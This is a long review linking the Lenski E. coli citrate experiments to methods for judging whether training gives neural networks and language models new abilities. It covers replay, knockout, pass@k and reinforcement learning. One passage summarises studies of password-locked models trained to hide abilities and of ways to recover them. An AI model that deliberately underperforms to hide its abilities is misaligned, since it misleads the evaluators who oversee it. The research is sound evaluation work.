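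Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, also contrasted historical contingency with intermittent selection as explanations of the delay. Van Hofwegen and colleagues favour intermittent selection, in which cells with extra copies of *citT* gain a small advantage each day after the glucose runs out, then lose it after the transfer because the extra copies reduce their fitness, so they rarely last long enough to acquire the promoter.

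### The reply, and what each side means by "new"

Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, where, according to Sandwalk (2016), they discussed the speed of the new results. The fullest published answer came from Leon and colleagues, who work with Lenski's populations. They inserted one copy of the active *citT* arrangement into the ancestor and into clones from many stages of the population's history. Each altered clone then competed against a copy of itself that carried a dummy insertion.

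In the ancestor, the arrangement raised fitness by about 1%, although the statistical support was weak. In typical clones from between 10,000 and 20,000 generations, it lowered fitness by about 5%, and in some side branches by more than 20%. By generation 29,000, it raised fitness by about 2.4%. Early in the experiment, many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1%, and cells carrying them would have displaced any citrate user. By generation 29,000, most of those improvements had already happened, and a gain of 2.4% was among the largest still available.

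These measurements change what potentiation means. The ancestor could probably have become a weak citrate user at any time, but without potentiation the trait would not have survived long enough to be refined. The measurements also explain why citrate use evolved so quickly in the 2016 experiments. When cells that can't use citrate starve, activating *citT* is an advantage whatever other mutations a cell carries, so selecting directly for citrate use hides the effect of the population's history.

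Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, remain unconvinced. They stress that weak and strong selection led to the same genetic solution. They add that Lenski's strain has a defect in the system that normally switches on *dctA*, so it needed an extra mutation that K-12, another common strain, does not. They think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have started using citrate quickly.

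That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the replays, because all 270 clones descended from the same defective strain and only the later ones produced citrate users. Minnich and Hovde also note that a virus can carry the citrate mutation into K-12 cells with no history of exposure to citrate. But those cells then grew in a liquid where citrate was the only food, so the result is weak evidence about whether the mutation would have lasted in Lenski's flasks.

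In a 2016 news report, *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Ashley Taylor called the debate more a matter of semantics than of science, which is fair as far as the word "new" is concerned. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020), a later paper from Lenski's group by Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, defines novelties as qualitatively new traits that let a population invade a niche it could not reach before, which is close to Mayr's definition. The citrate users clearly qualify under this definition. Van Hofwegen and colleagues require a gene with a new function, and the function of *citT* has not changed, so the citrate users do not meet their standard. Most of the genetic mechanisms that Hall and Kerney reviewed would not meet it either, because they reuse existing genes.

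The argument about history is a factual one, about whether earlier mutations affected the chance of the trait taking hold. The replays and competition experiments show that they did in Lenski's flasks.

### Four tests for a network

The main evidence in the dispute came from four kinds of experiment: replay, direct selection, knockout and a search for precursors. Each has a counterpart in machine learning, where the closest thing to a frozen sample is a checkpoint, a copy of a network's weights saved during training.

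| Test | In the bacteria | In a network | Result that counts for novelty | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Restart evolution from frozen samples | Repeat the later training from several checkpoints | Only later checkpoints acquire the behaviour | The earliest checkpoint acquires it just as often and as fast |
| Direct selection | Make citrate the main food | Fine-tune briefly for the behaviour | The model needs as much training as one known to lack the ability | A handful of examples is enough |
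| Knockout | Delete *citT* | Disable a component | The behaviour depends on a component that formed during the training in question | It depends on a component that did the same job in the earlier model |
| Search for precursors | Look for the gene and for earlier mutations | Sample from earlier checkpoints and examine their internals | A search that can find known precursors finds none | Earlier checkpoints show the behaviour in a rare or weak form |

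For the citrate users, the replays support the claim of novelty, while the deletion of *citT* counts against it at the level of the gene. The trait was outside the ancestor's repertoire by any practical standard, but it needed only a new connection between old parts. It is therefore a case of composition, like Qu's models that had learned two operations but never combined them.

Replaying training from saved checkpoints can help test whether a new capability depends on something learned earlier. Suppose a chess network learns to make good queen sacrifices after a million games of self-play. A researcher could restart training several times from checkpoints at 100,000 and 900,000 games, giving every restart the same number of further games. If only the later checkpoint learns the sacrifice, the network may have learned something it depends on in the intervening games. But the later checkpoint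 has also had more practice of every kind. To test whether general practice explains the difference, the researcher could give the early checkpoint 800,000 games that start without queens before the restarts. If it then learns the sacrifice as readily as the later checkpoint, general practice was enough.

Replay should be combined with sampling, which can show whether a checkpoint already produces the behaviour at a low rate. A checkpoint that sacrifices its queen once in a million suitable positions may learn the sacrifice faster than one that never makes it, and without sampling, the researcher would mistake a rare behaviour for preparation.

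When an ability appears quickly, this shows that the system could acquire it easily, but not that the system already had it. In the 2016 direct-selection experiment, the bacteria could not use citrate at the start, and each new citrate user needed at least one mutation. Brief fine-tuning can similarly add a small missing part of an ability to a trained network.

Researchers can calibrate the test on models whose abilities they know. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did so in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using language models much weaker than today's. They trained each model to perform at its best only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, the model looked incompetent, but the researchers knew it had the ability.

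A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a hidden ability in full. Fine-tuning on one hidden ability also tended to restore others, including some behind different passwords. This wider recovery is better evidence that an ability was hidden than fast learning alone, because examples from one subject can't teach a model a different subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, though they warned that elicitation may be less reliable then.

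A password is an unusually simple way to hide an ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built models whose abilities were harder to recover, by disrupting the internal activity that the ability relied on. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks, so a tester who tried only prompting would have recorded the coding ability as absent.

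The test also needs an equivalent of the strain without *citT*. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, comes close to providing one. They trained language models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons. These models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, while models that had only learned to suppress the knowledge stopped resisting much sooner. The gap between a few demonstrations and hundreds of millions of tokens is encouraging for direct selection as a test. But one experiment measured a skill and the other measured knowledge of facts. A model has to learn facts from data, whereas it might assemble a skill from parts it already has.

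The timing of a knockout determines what it can show. If a researcher disables a component of the finished network and the behaviour disappears, the behaviour uses that component. The 13 bacteria that lost the duplication and the trait together are evidence of this kind. If the researcher disables the component before training and the behaviour never develops, it could not develop by another route, at least in the time allowed. The strain without *citT* is an example of this second test.

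The result of a knockout can depend on how long the experiment runs. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also deleted *dctA* from some bacteria. In the flasks with added glucose or glycerol, these bacteria had produced no citrate users after 63 days, so the gene looked indispensable. In a flask with only citrate, one such strain evolved to use it after 134 days, apparently through a different transporter. A network may likewise find a substitute for a missing part if it trains for long enough. A knockout can also do general damage, so a chess network that stops sacrificing its queen should still play ordinary positions well before anyone concludes that the missing component was responsible for the sacrifices.

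Leon and colleagues did the reverse of a knockout by adding the new part to older cells. A researcher could similarly copy a component from a late checkpoint into an early one. Success would show that the component was what the early network lacked, but failure would be hard to interpret, because the early network may encode information in a way that the transplanted component can't use.

**Search for precursors.** A search can easily miss a precursor, as the history of *gltA* shows. Quandt and colleagues detected the first *gltA* mutation in samples from generation 25,000, could not detect it at 30,000, and found it again at 33,000. Later mutations then reversed its effect. Comparing only the ancestor with the final population would have shown that the enzyme had become slightly less active, but would have missed the period of increased activity that helped the new trait survive. Comparing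 only a base model with its final version could mislead in the same way, so intermediate checkpoints are worth keeping.

Precursors are also easier to find when researchers know what to look for. The *gltA* mutation affected growth on acetate, and nobody would have identified it as a step towards citrate use before that ability evolved. Failing to find precursors is therefore weak evidence of novelty unless the same search can find the known precursors of another behaviour.

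### How far the analogy with evolution holds

A flask holds a varied population of cells, in which several lineages may compete for thousands of generations, whereas a training run usually has one network. Biologists conclude that late samples evolved the trait more often by counting across many clones. The equivalent count for networks requires many separate runs with different random choices, which is affordable for small models but rarely for large ones.

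A few runs can easily mislead. Blount and colleagues report that 8 of the 37 clones they could assign to the lineage that evolved citrate use produced citrate users in the replays. If a checkpoint had the same chance of acquiring some behaviour in each rerun, about 22%, five reruns would all fail roughly 30% of the time.

Resuming a network's training also requires more than its saved weights. Many training methods keep running averages of recent gradients, and the step size usually shrinks on a fixed schedule. A late checkpoint restarted with tiny steps might fail to learn something because its weights barely change. Researchers therefore have to restore or equalise both the averages and the step size, which isn't necessary with a thawed bacterium because the cell already contains everything it needs.

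Changes also arise differently in bacteria and networks. The duplication that activated *citT* had to occur by chance before selection could act on it, whereas gradient descent calculates each change. If a network takes a long time to learn a behaviour from worked examples, the delay is more likely to come from a small gradient towards that behaviour, or from other improvements dominating the updates, than from the wait for a chance event.

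Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The weight changes follow a calculated slope, but the slope depends on which answers the model happens to produce, as Qu's experiments showed. The sampled answers therefore act somewhat like mutations, and rare ones matter, as rare mutations do. Unlike mutations, though, they are far from blind, because they draw on everything the model has already learned.

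Gradient descent also changes all the weights at once. In four of the replayed citrate users, the team could compare the genome with the parent clone's, and found only one to three mutations besides those affecting *citT*, few enough to check individually. Two checkpoints of a network may differ in every weight, and a list of the differences would explain almost nothing. In networks, the knockout and precursor tests therefore depend on methods for finding meaningful components.

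Potentiation carries over fairly well to trained networks despite these differences. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can make a change because of its later benefits. The *gltA* mutation spread because it helped the bacteria use acetate, and gradient descent adjusts a network to do better on its current task. In both cases, a change that improves one ability can put an unrelated one within reach.

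### One large selection or many small ones

Some findings about neural networks support a stronger claim, that ordinary training is a single round of selection from a large pool of variation, the network's random starting weights. A big network contains a vast number of smaller networks, and on this view training finds those that happen to suit the task. If so, training would create little, and every trained behaviour would have a precursor in the starting weights.

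The best-known version is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained a network to classify images, removed the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their original random values. Retrained alone, the smaller network often matched the full one with less than a fifth of the connections. It did worse when they gave it new random weights, so its success depended on the original random values as well as the pattern of connections.

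Ramanujan and colleagues went further in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), leaving all the weights at random values and learning only which connections to keep. A subnetwork chosen this way from a large random network matched the accuracy of a smaller network trained in the ordinary way.

If training draws on a fixed supply of random variation in the initial weights, it should be possible to use that supply up. Dohare and colleagues reported something like this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), where networks trained on a long series of tasks became steadily worse at learning new ones. Continually resetting a few little-used units to random values prevented the decline. The researchers concluded that continual learning needs a lasting source of random variation as well as gradient descent.

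In cumulative selection, each round starts from the result of the last. Richard Dawkins compared this with pure chance in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), using a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. A program that types all the characters at random has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of producing the line, while one that copies its best attempt with occasional errors, and keeps the closest copy each time, produces it in a few dozen generations. The citrate-using bacteria also evolved cumulatively, with extra copies of *citT* and the *dctA* mutation building on the first duplication. Gradient descent is cumulative too, since each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

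The evidence for a single selection is weaker than it first appears. Ramanujan and colleagues found their subnetwork by adjusting a score for each connection over many steps, so even their selection was cumulative. In later work on larger networks, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found that resetting the surviving connections to their initial values no longer worked well. They had to reset them to their values after a short period of training, which had evidently added something that the random weights lacked.

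The initial weights clearly affect what a network learns, but precursors are so easy to find among them that finding one doesn't settle whether a behaviour is new. A search for precursors must therefore use a stricter criterion, such as a component that already does the job or one that can do it after a stated amount of further training. All twelve of Lenski's populations started with the gene *citT*, but Blount and colleagues reported in 2020 that, after 70,000 generations, eleven of them still could not use the citrate in their flasks.

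## Does reinforcement learning give language models abilities their base models lacked?

To test whether reinforcement learning gave a language model a new ability, researchers usually take problems that the trained model can solve, give each one to the base model hundreds or thousands of times, and check whether any attempt succeeds. Some groups report that the base model could already solve almost all of these problems, while others have found some that only the trained model solves.

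### What the reward can reinforce

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For math problems, the program compares the final answer with the known one without checking the reasoning. For coding problems, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

The standard algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets an "advantage" of (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one solution in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, no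 reward differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will produce a correct solution in only about 1.6% of groups of eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no signal. RLVR could still produce something new, because all of a model's solutions come from the same weights. Rewards on easier problems may make a correct solution to a hard one more likely, and later rounds can then reinforce it.

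### Success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Testers could estimate it by sampling exactly k attempts, but the result would vary a lot from one test to the next. They instead sample a larger number n, count the correct attempts c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only failures, so pass@3 is about 53%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

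Training can raise a model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a benchmark with probability 0.002 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.2%, and its pass@1024 is 1 − 0.998¹⁰²⁴, or about 87%. After training, the model solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 48%, but its pass@1024 falls to 80%.

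The trained model outperforms the base model until about 800 attempts, where the two curves cross. Training multiplied the chance of success by 300 on most problems and reduced it to zero on the others, and it made no previously unsolvable problem solvable. At 128 attempts the trained model leads by 80% to 23%, so a tester who stopped there would miss the crossing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve.

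### Evidence that the base model could already do it

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when both were given many. This held in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The main mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. They sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the two competition sets.

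The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

The gap widened with training. In a separate experiment on 821 problems the model had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps of GRPO, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of that fall came after step 150, when pass@256 was still 68.3%. The trained model's answers also became less varied, which could explain the loss. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's choice of words as random as the base model's. That helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

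They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one batch of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Solving the same problems doesn't mean using the same reasoning, so Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is

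exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ))

where T is the number of tokens in the solution and P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A low value means that the model predicts the text well. For two AIME problems, they took 16 solutions from each model and calculated their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's solutions scored about as low as the base model's own most typical ones.

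Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare choice that decides the outcome. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token that the base model would pick once in 10,000 times raises the perplexity by less than 1%. Such choices may matter. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) that a base model gets most of the improvement from training if it uses the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens.

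The sampling results have held up better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved after it. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. But these problems were easy for the base model, which already had an average success rate of 23.5% on them. It had failed them in the original test only because that test used the most likely token at every step.

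### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a weaker model is trained to reproduce solutions written by a stronger one. They tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its pass@k stayed clearly above its base model's at every k tested, while a version trained by reinforcement learning lost its lead as k grew.

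A distilled model learns from a teacher model's good solutions, so it doesn't have to find them itself first. It may gain abilities its own base model lacked, but the teacher already had them.

A comparison between two released models can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the training data. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, came closer by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same starting model, using the same collection of problems. Fine-tuning matched or increased the number of problems the starting model could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in one attempt (40.8%, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model), but the fine-tuned model solved more within 256 attempts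 (66.9%, compared with 55.2%).

### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

The best-known counter-evidence comes from ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2025. They suspected that earlier experiments had trained models on a single subject, often mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration began. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer than usual, on mathematics, logic puzzles and other tasks.

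Long training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so ProRL included several measures to keep them varied. Many RLVR methods penalize a model for drifting far from a fixed reference copy. One of ProRL's measures was to replace this copy from time to time, so the model could gradually move further from where it started. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model learned to solve problems that the starting model had failed to solve at every number of attempts they tried, especially in kinds of puzzle where the starting model was weak.

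Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested its released models with many more attempts per question, up to 8,192 in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the second version of ProRL both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793.

Many of ProRL's apparent gains disappeared when the models got more attempts per question. On a hard version of graph colouring, where connected points must get different colours, ProRL solved 96% of the questions with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both solved all of them. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

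Chance probably accounts for some of the 48 new successes. If both models solve a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, and each makes 4,096 attempts, there is about a 23% chance that only the trained model succeeds. But luck on individual questions is a poor explanation for ProRL's lead on three kinds of puzzle, including another version of graph colouring, because that lead held across a whole set of questions, up to the largest sample that Wu and colleagues report.

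Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide a cleaner case. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. They invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions in that form during pretraining. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

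Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every reward was zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This had stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, but those few were enough for training to work with a reward that counted only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole set.

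If the original model had the same success rate on every puzzle, 12,800 failures would put that rate below about 0.02%. The model did write programs that passed some of the tests, and training gave those programs partial credit until complete solutions appeared. The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the original model effectively never wrote, but it doesn't show whether the model learned new skills or combined old ones.

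### How both sets of results can be right

Pretraining includes a great deal of mathematics, which leaves little room for new successes there. In Wu and colleagues' retest, the starting model solved most mathematics questions within a few thousand attempts and failed only 136. ProRL solved 9 of those, or about 7%. On other subjects, the starting model failed 705 questions, and ProRL solved 39 of them, or about 6%. Because the two rates are similar, the difference between 9 and 39 is weak evidence about whether a model's abilities are harder to extend in mathematics.

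A single curve can also hide gains. ProRL's 48 new successes and 175 losses produce the same lower score at large k as 127 losses and no gains would. Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake trained ones therefore doesn't rule out that training added some abilities. Checking for these requires comparing the lists of solved problems, as they did for AIME and part of a coding benchmark.

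The training signal probably matters more than the number of steps. Yue and colleagues' model lost coverage as training went on. ProRL's second version gained more questions than its first (48 against 36) but also lost more (175 against 163). In the Manufactoria experiment, the model needed partial credit to go from no success to complete success, and most of the mathematics experiments gave no partial credit. Other researchers overcome the initial lack of success by starting with easier problems or teaching the component skills first.

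The experiments also started from different kinds of models. ProRL began with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 by distillation, and Sun and colleagues began with one that had been trained further after pretraining, so neither used a base model in the strict sense. Their results concern what reinforcement learning can add to an earlier model, and can't show how much of the final ability came from pretraining. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

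### How rare is too rare?

A language model assigns every token a probability above zero, so it also assigns some probability to every finite text. In this literal sense, a base model can already produce any text, and no training could add to what it can produce.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by counting a question as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. Checking a lower threshold takes more samples. If all 128 samples fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 2.3%, and with 16,384 failed samples that bound drops to about 0.02%.

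Any threshold for the number of attempts is a choice, but the purpose of the test can justify it. A solution that appears once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward in a training run that samples 16 solutions at a time, so someone studying that run could reasonably count the solution as missing from the base model. Someone checking whether a released model could do harm might instead set the threshold at the number of attempts a determined user could afford.

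### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Large values of k also reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, and 1,024 guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. A base model can do better than that by narrowing the range, without solving the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of problems with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached a perfect score after 8,192 attempts.

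Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed AIME problems that the model sometimes answered correctly without working them out, and the curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate under 5%. The base model had solved seven of these on AIME. One case was unclear, but five of the other six had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding problems, where guessing is less of a concern because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

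Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. They could not read so many solutions themselves, so they had another language model judge each one several times.

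The base model caught up by the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was also checked, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

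These results suggest that guessing had inflated the base model's score on AIME, at least for this pair of models. The estimate of how much depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge tended to reject valid but badly laid out solutions, it would penalise the base model unfairly, since base models often write untidily. It would help the base model if it sometimes accepted flawed reasoning, because the base model had more flawed solutions. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand and acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

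They also prove that rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often (at rate α) than flawed reasoning does (at rate β). If p is the share of solutions with sound reasoning, then in a large group a sound solution has an average advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and a flawed one has −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. But if p is zero, there are no sound solutions to favour. The proof explains amplification, in which sound reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some.

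### Matching reinforcement learning without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better solutions more frequent, a different way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method called power sampling, which samples complete solutions in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the solution and α is set to 4. This makes likely solutions much more likely and nearly eliminates unlikely ones.

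A common shortcut is to lower the "temperature", which sharpens the choice of each token separately and can give a different result from sharpening whole solutions. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6. With α equal to 2, sharpening the choice of opening compares 0.4² with 0.6², or 0.16 with 0.36, and favours the second opening. Sharpening whole solutions compares 0.4² with three times 0.2², or 0.16 with 0.12, and favours the first.

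Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program generates part of a solution, picks a random point in it, and regenerates everything after that point. It then compares the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. It repeats this ten times before extending the solution. The method doesn't check answers or change the model's weights, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

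The table gives their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with one final answer per problem.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four percentage points of reinforcement learning, and it did better on a coding benchmark. Lowering the temperature alone produced much of the gain, so most of what GRPO added on MATH500 was available from the base model by changing one setting. The Phi result is less informative because GRPO barely improved that model in mathematics and made it worse at coding.

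Two papers mainly made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the waiting time more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark while running 7 to 40 times faster.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the original power sampling method on harder problems, using models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On MATH500 it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points but remained about 10 points behind reinforcement learning. The results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampling at a fairly low temperature, which already captured some of the benefit. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. The 8-billion-weight model scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with power sampling, 20.0% with ordinary sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning.

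The sampler had trouble with long solutions. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. A better sampler might recover more of the gain.

Even a perfect sampler of this kind would favour whatever the base model already writes most often, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model writes one particular wrong solution 60% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. With α equal to 4, power sampling turns the 12 to 1 odds against the right solution into more than 20,000 to 1. Reinforcement learning would reward the right solution and could make it the usual response, although the base model could already write it.

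## Can new abilities arise from combining old ones?

Competition problems are a poor test for new abilities, because outsiders rarely know what a model's pretraining data contained. If a model solves a problem only after reinforcement learning, the method may have been in the pretraining data, or the model may have assembled it from simpler methods during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement about new abilities to this lack of information about pretraining data.

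Many researchers therefore invent tasks, as Qu did with operations on digit strings, so that no model can have been trained on the rules before. They can teach each rule separately, check that the model has learned it, and then test combinations that did not appear in training. But most of these tasks, including Qu's, are far simpler than real mathematics.

### How better steps add up

Suppose a problem takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ. With 30 steps and p = 0.5, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. Raising p to 0.95 less than doubles its success rate on each step, but it then solves the whole problem about 21% of the time. A model can therefore go from almost never solving a problem to solving it regularly by becoming more reliable at steps it could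 already do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calls this obstacle the multiplicative barrier and tests it on four unusual systems of algebra. In one, modelled on the Enigma cipher machine, each element is three letters. Combining two elements means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z, so ACZ and BBC give BDB. Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families received reinforcement learning on single operations only and were tested on problems that required two to five operations in a row.

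Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. Training raised the success rate to at least one in eight on 22.6% of those failed problems, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The paper's example, a chain of five steps, is too short to show the full strength of the argument. If a model has a 0.3 probability of success at each step, it completes the chain 0.24% of the time, and raising that probability to 0.7 raises the success rate to 17%. At 0.24%, a model would usually fail all 128 attempts but succeed at least once in 1,000, so some of the problems that looked impossible could probably be solved, just rarely.

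The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so one skill can get worse if the others improve more.

### Learning f and g, then f(g(x))

The calculation assumes that the model attempts every step. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model can know the steps without attempting them all. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeated letters and another reverses a string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

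In the first stage, the researchers gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights the code of one function at a time and had it work out the function's output for a given string. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to remember what each function did. Training a model on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning.

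In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained the model on pairs from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had already learned each test function separately but had not practised combining any of them in this stage.

One experiment compared three kinds of second-stage training. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If mistakes were independent, accuracy would then be about 81% on pairs of functions and 73% on triples.

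| | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from 90% on single functions | 81% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%. The researchers used another language model to classify the errors on combinations of three. Before this training, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its responses and misread its structure in more than a third. Afterwards it never ignored the combination, and its main error, in 55% of responses, was misapplying a single function.

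On hard problems with five functions, the lead of a model trained on both single functions and pairs over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark mixing easy and hard problems can hide a new skill.

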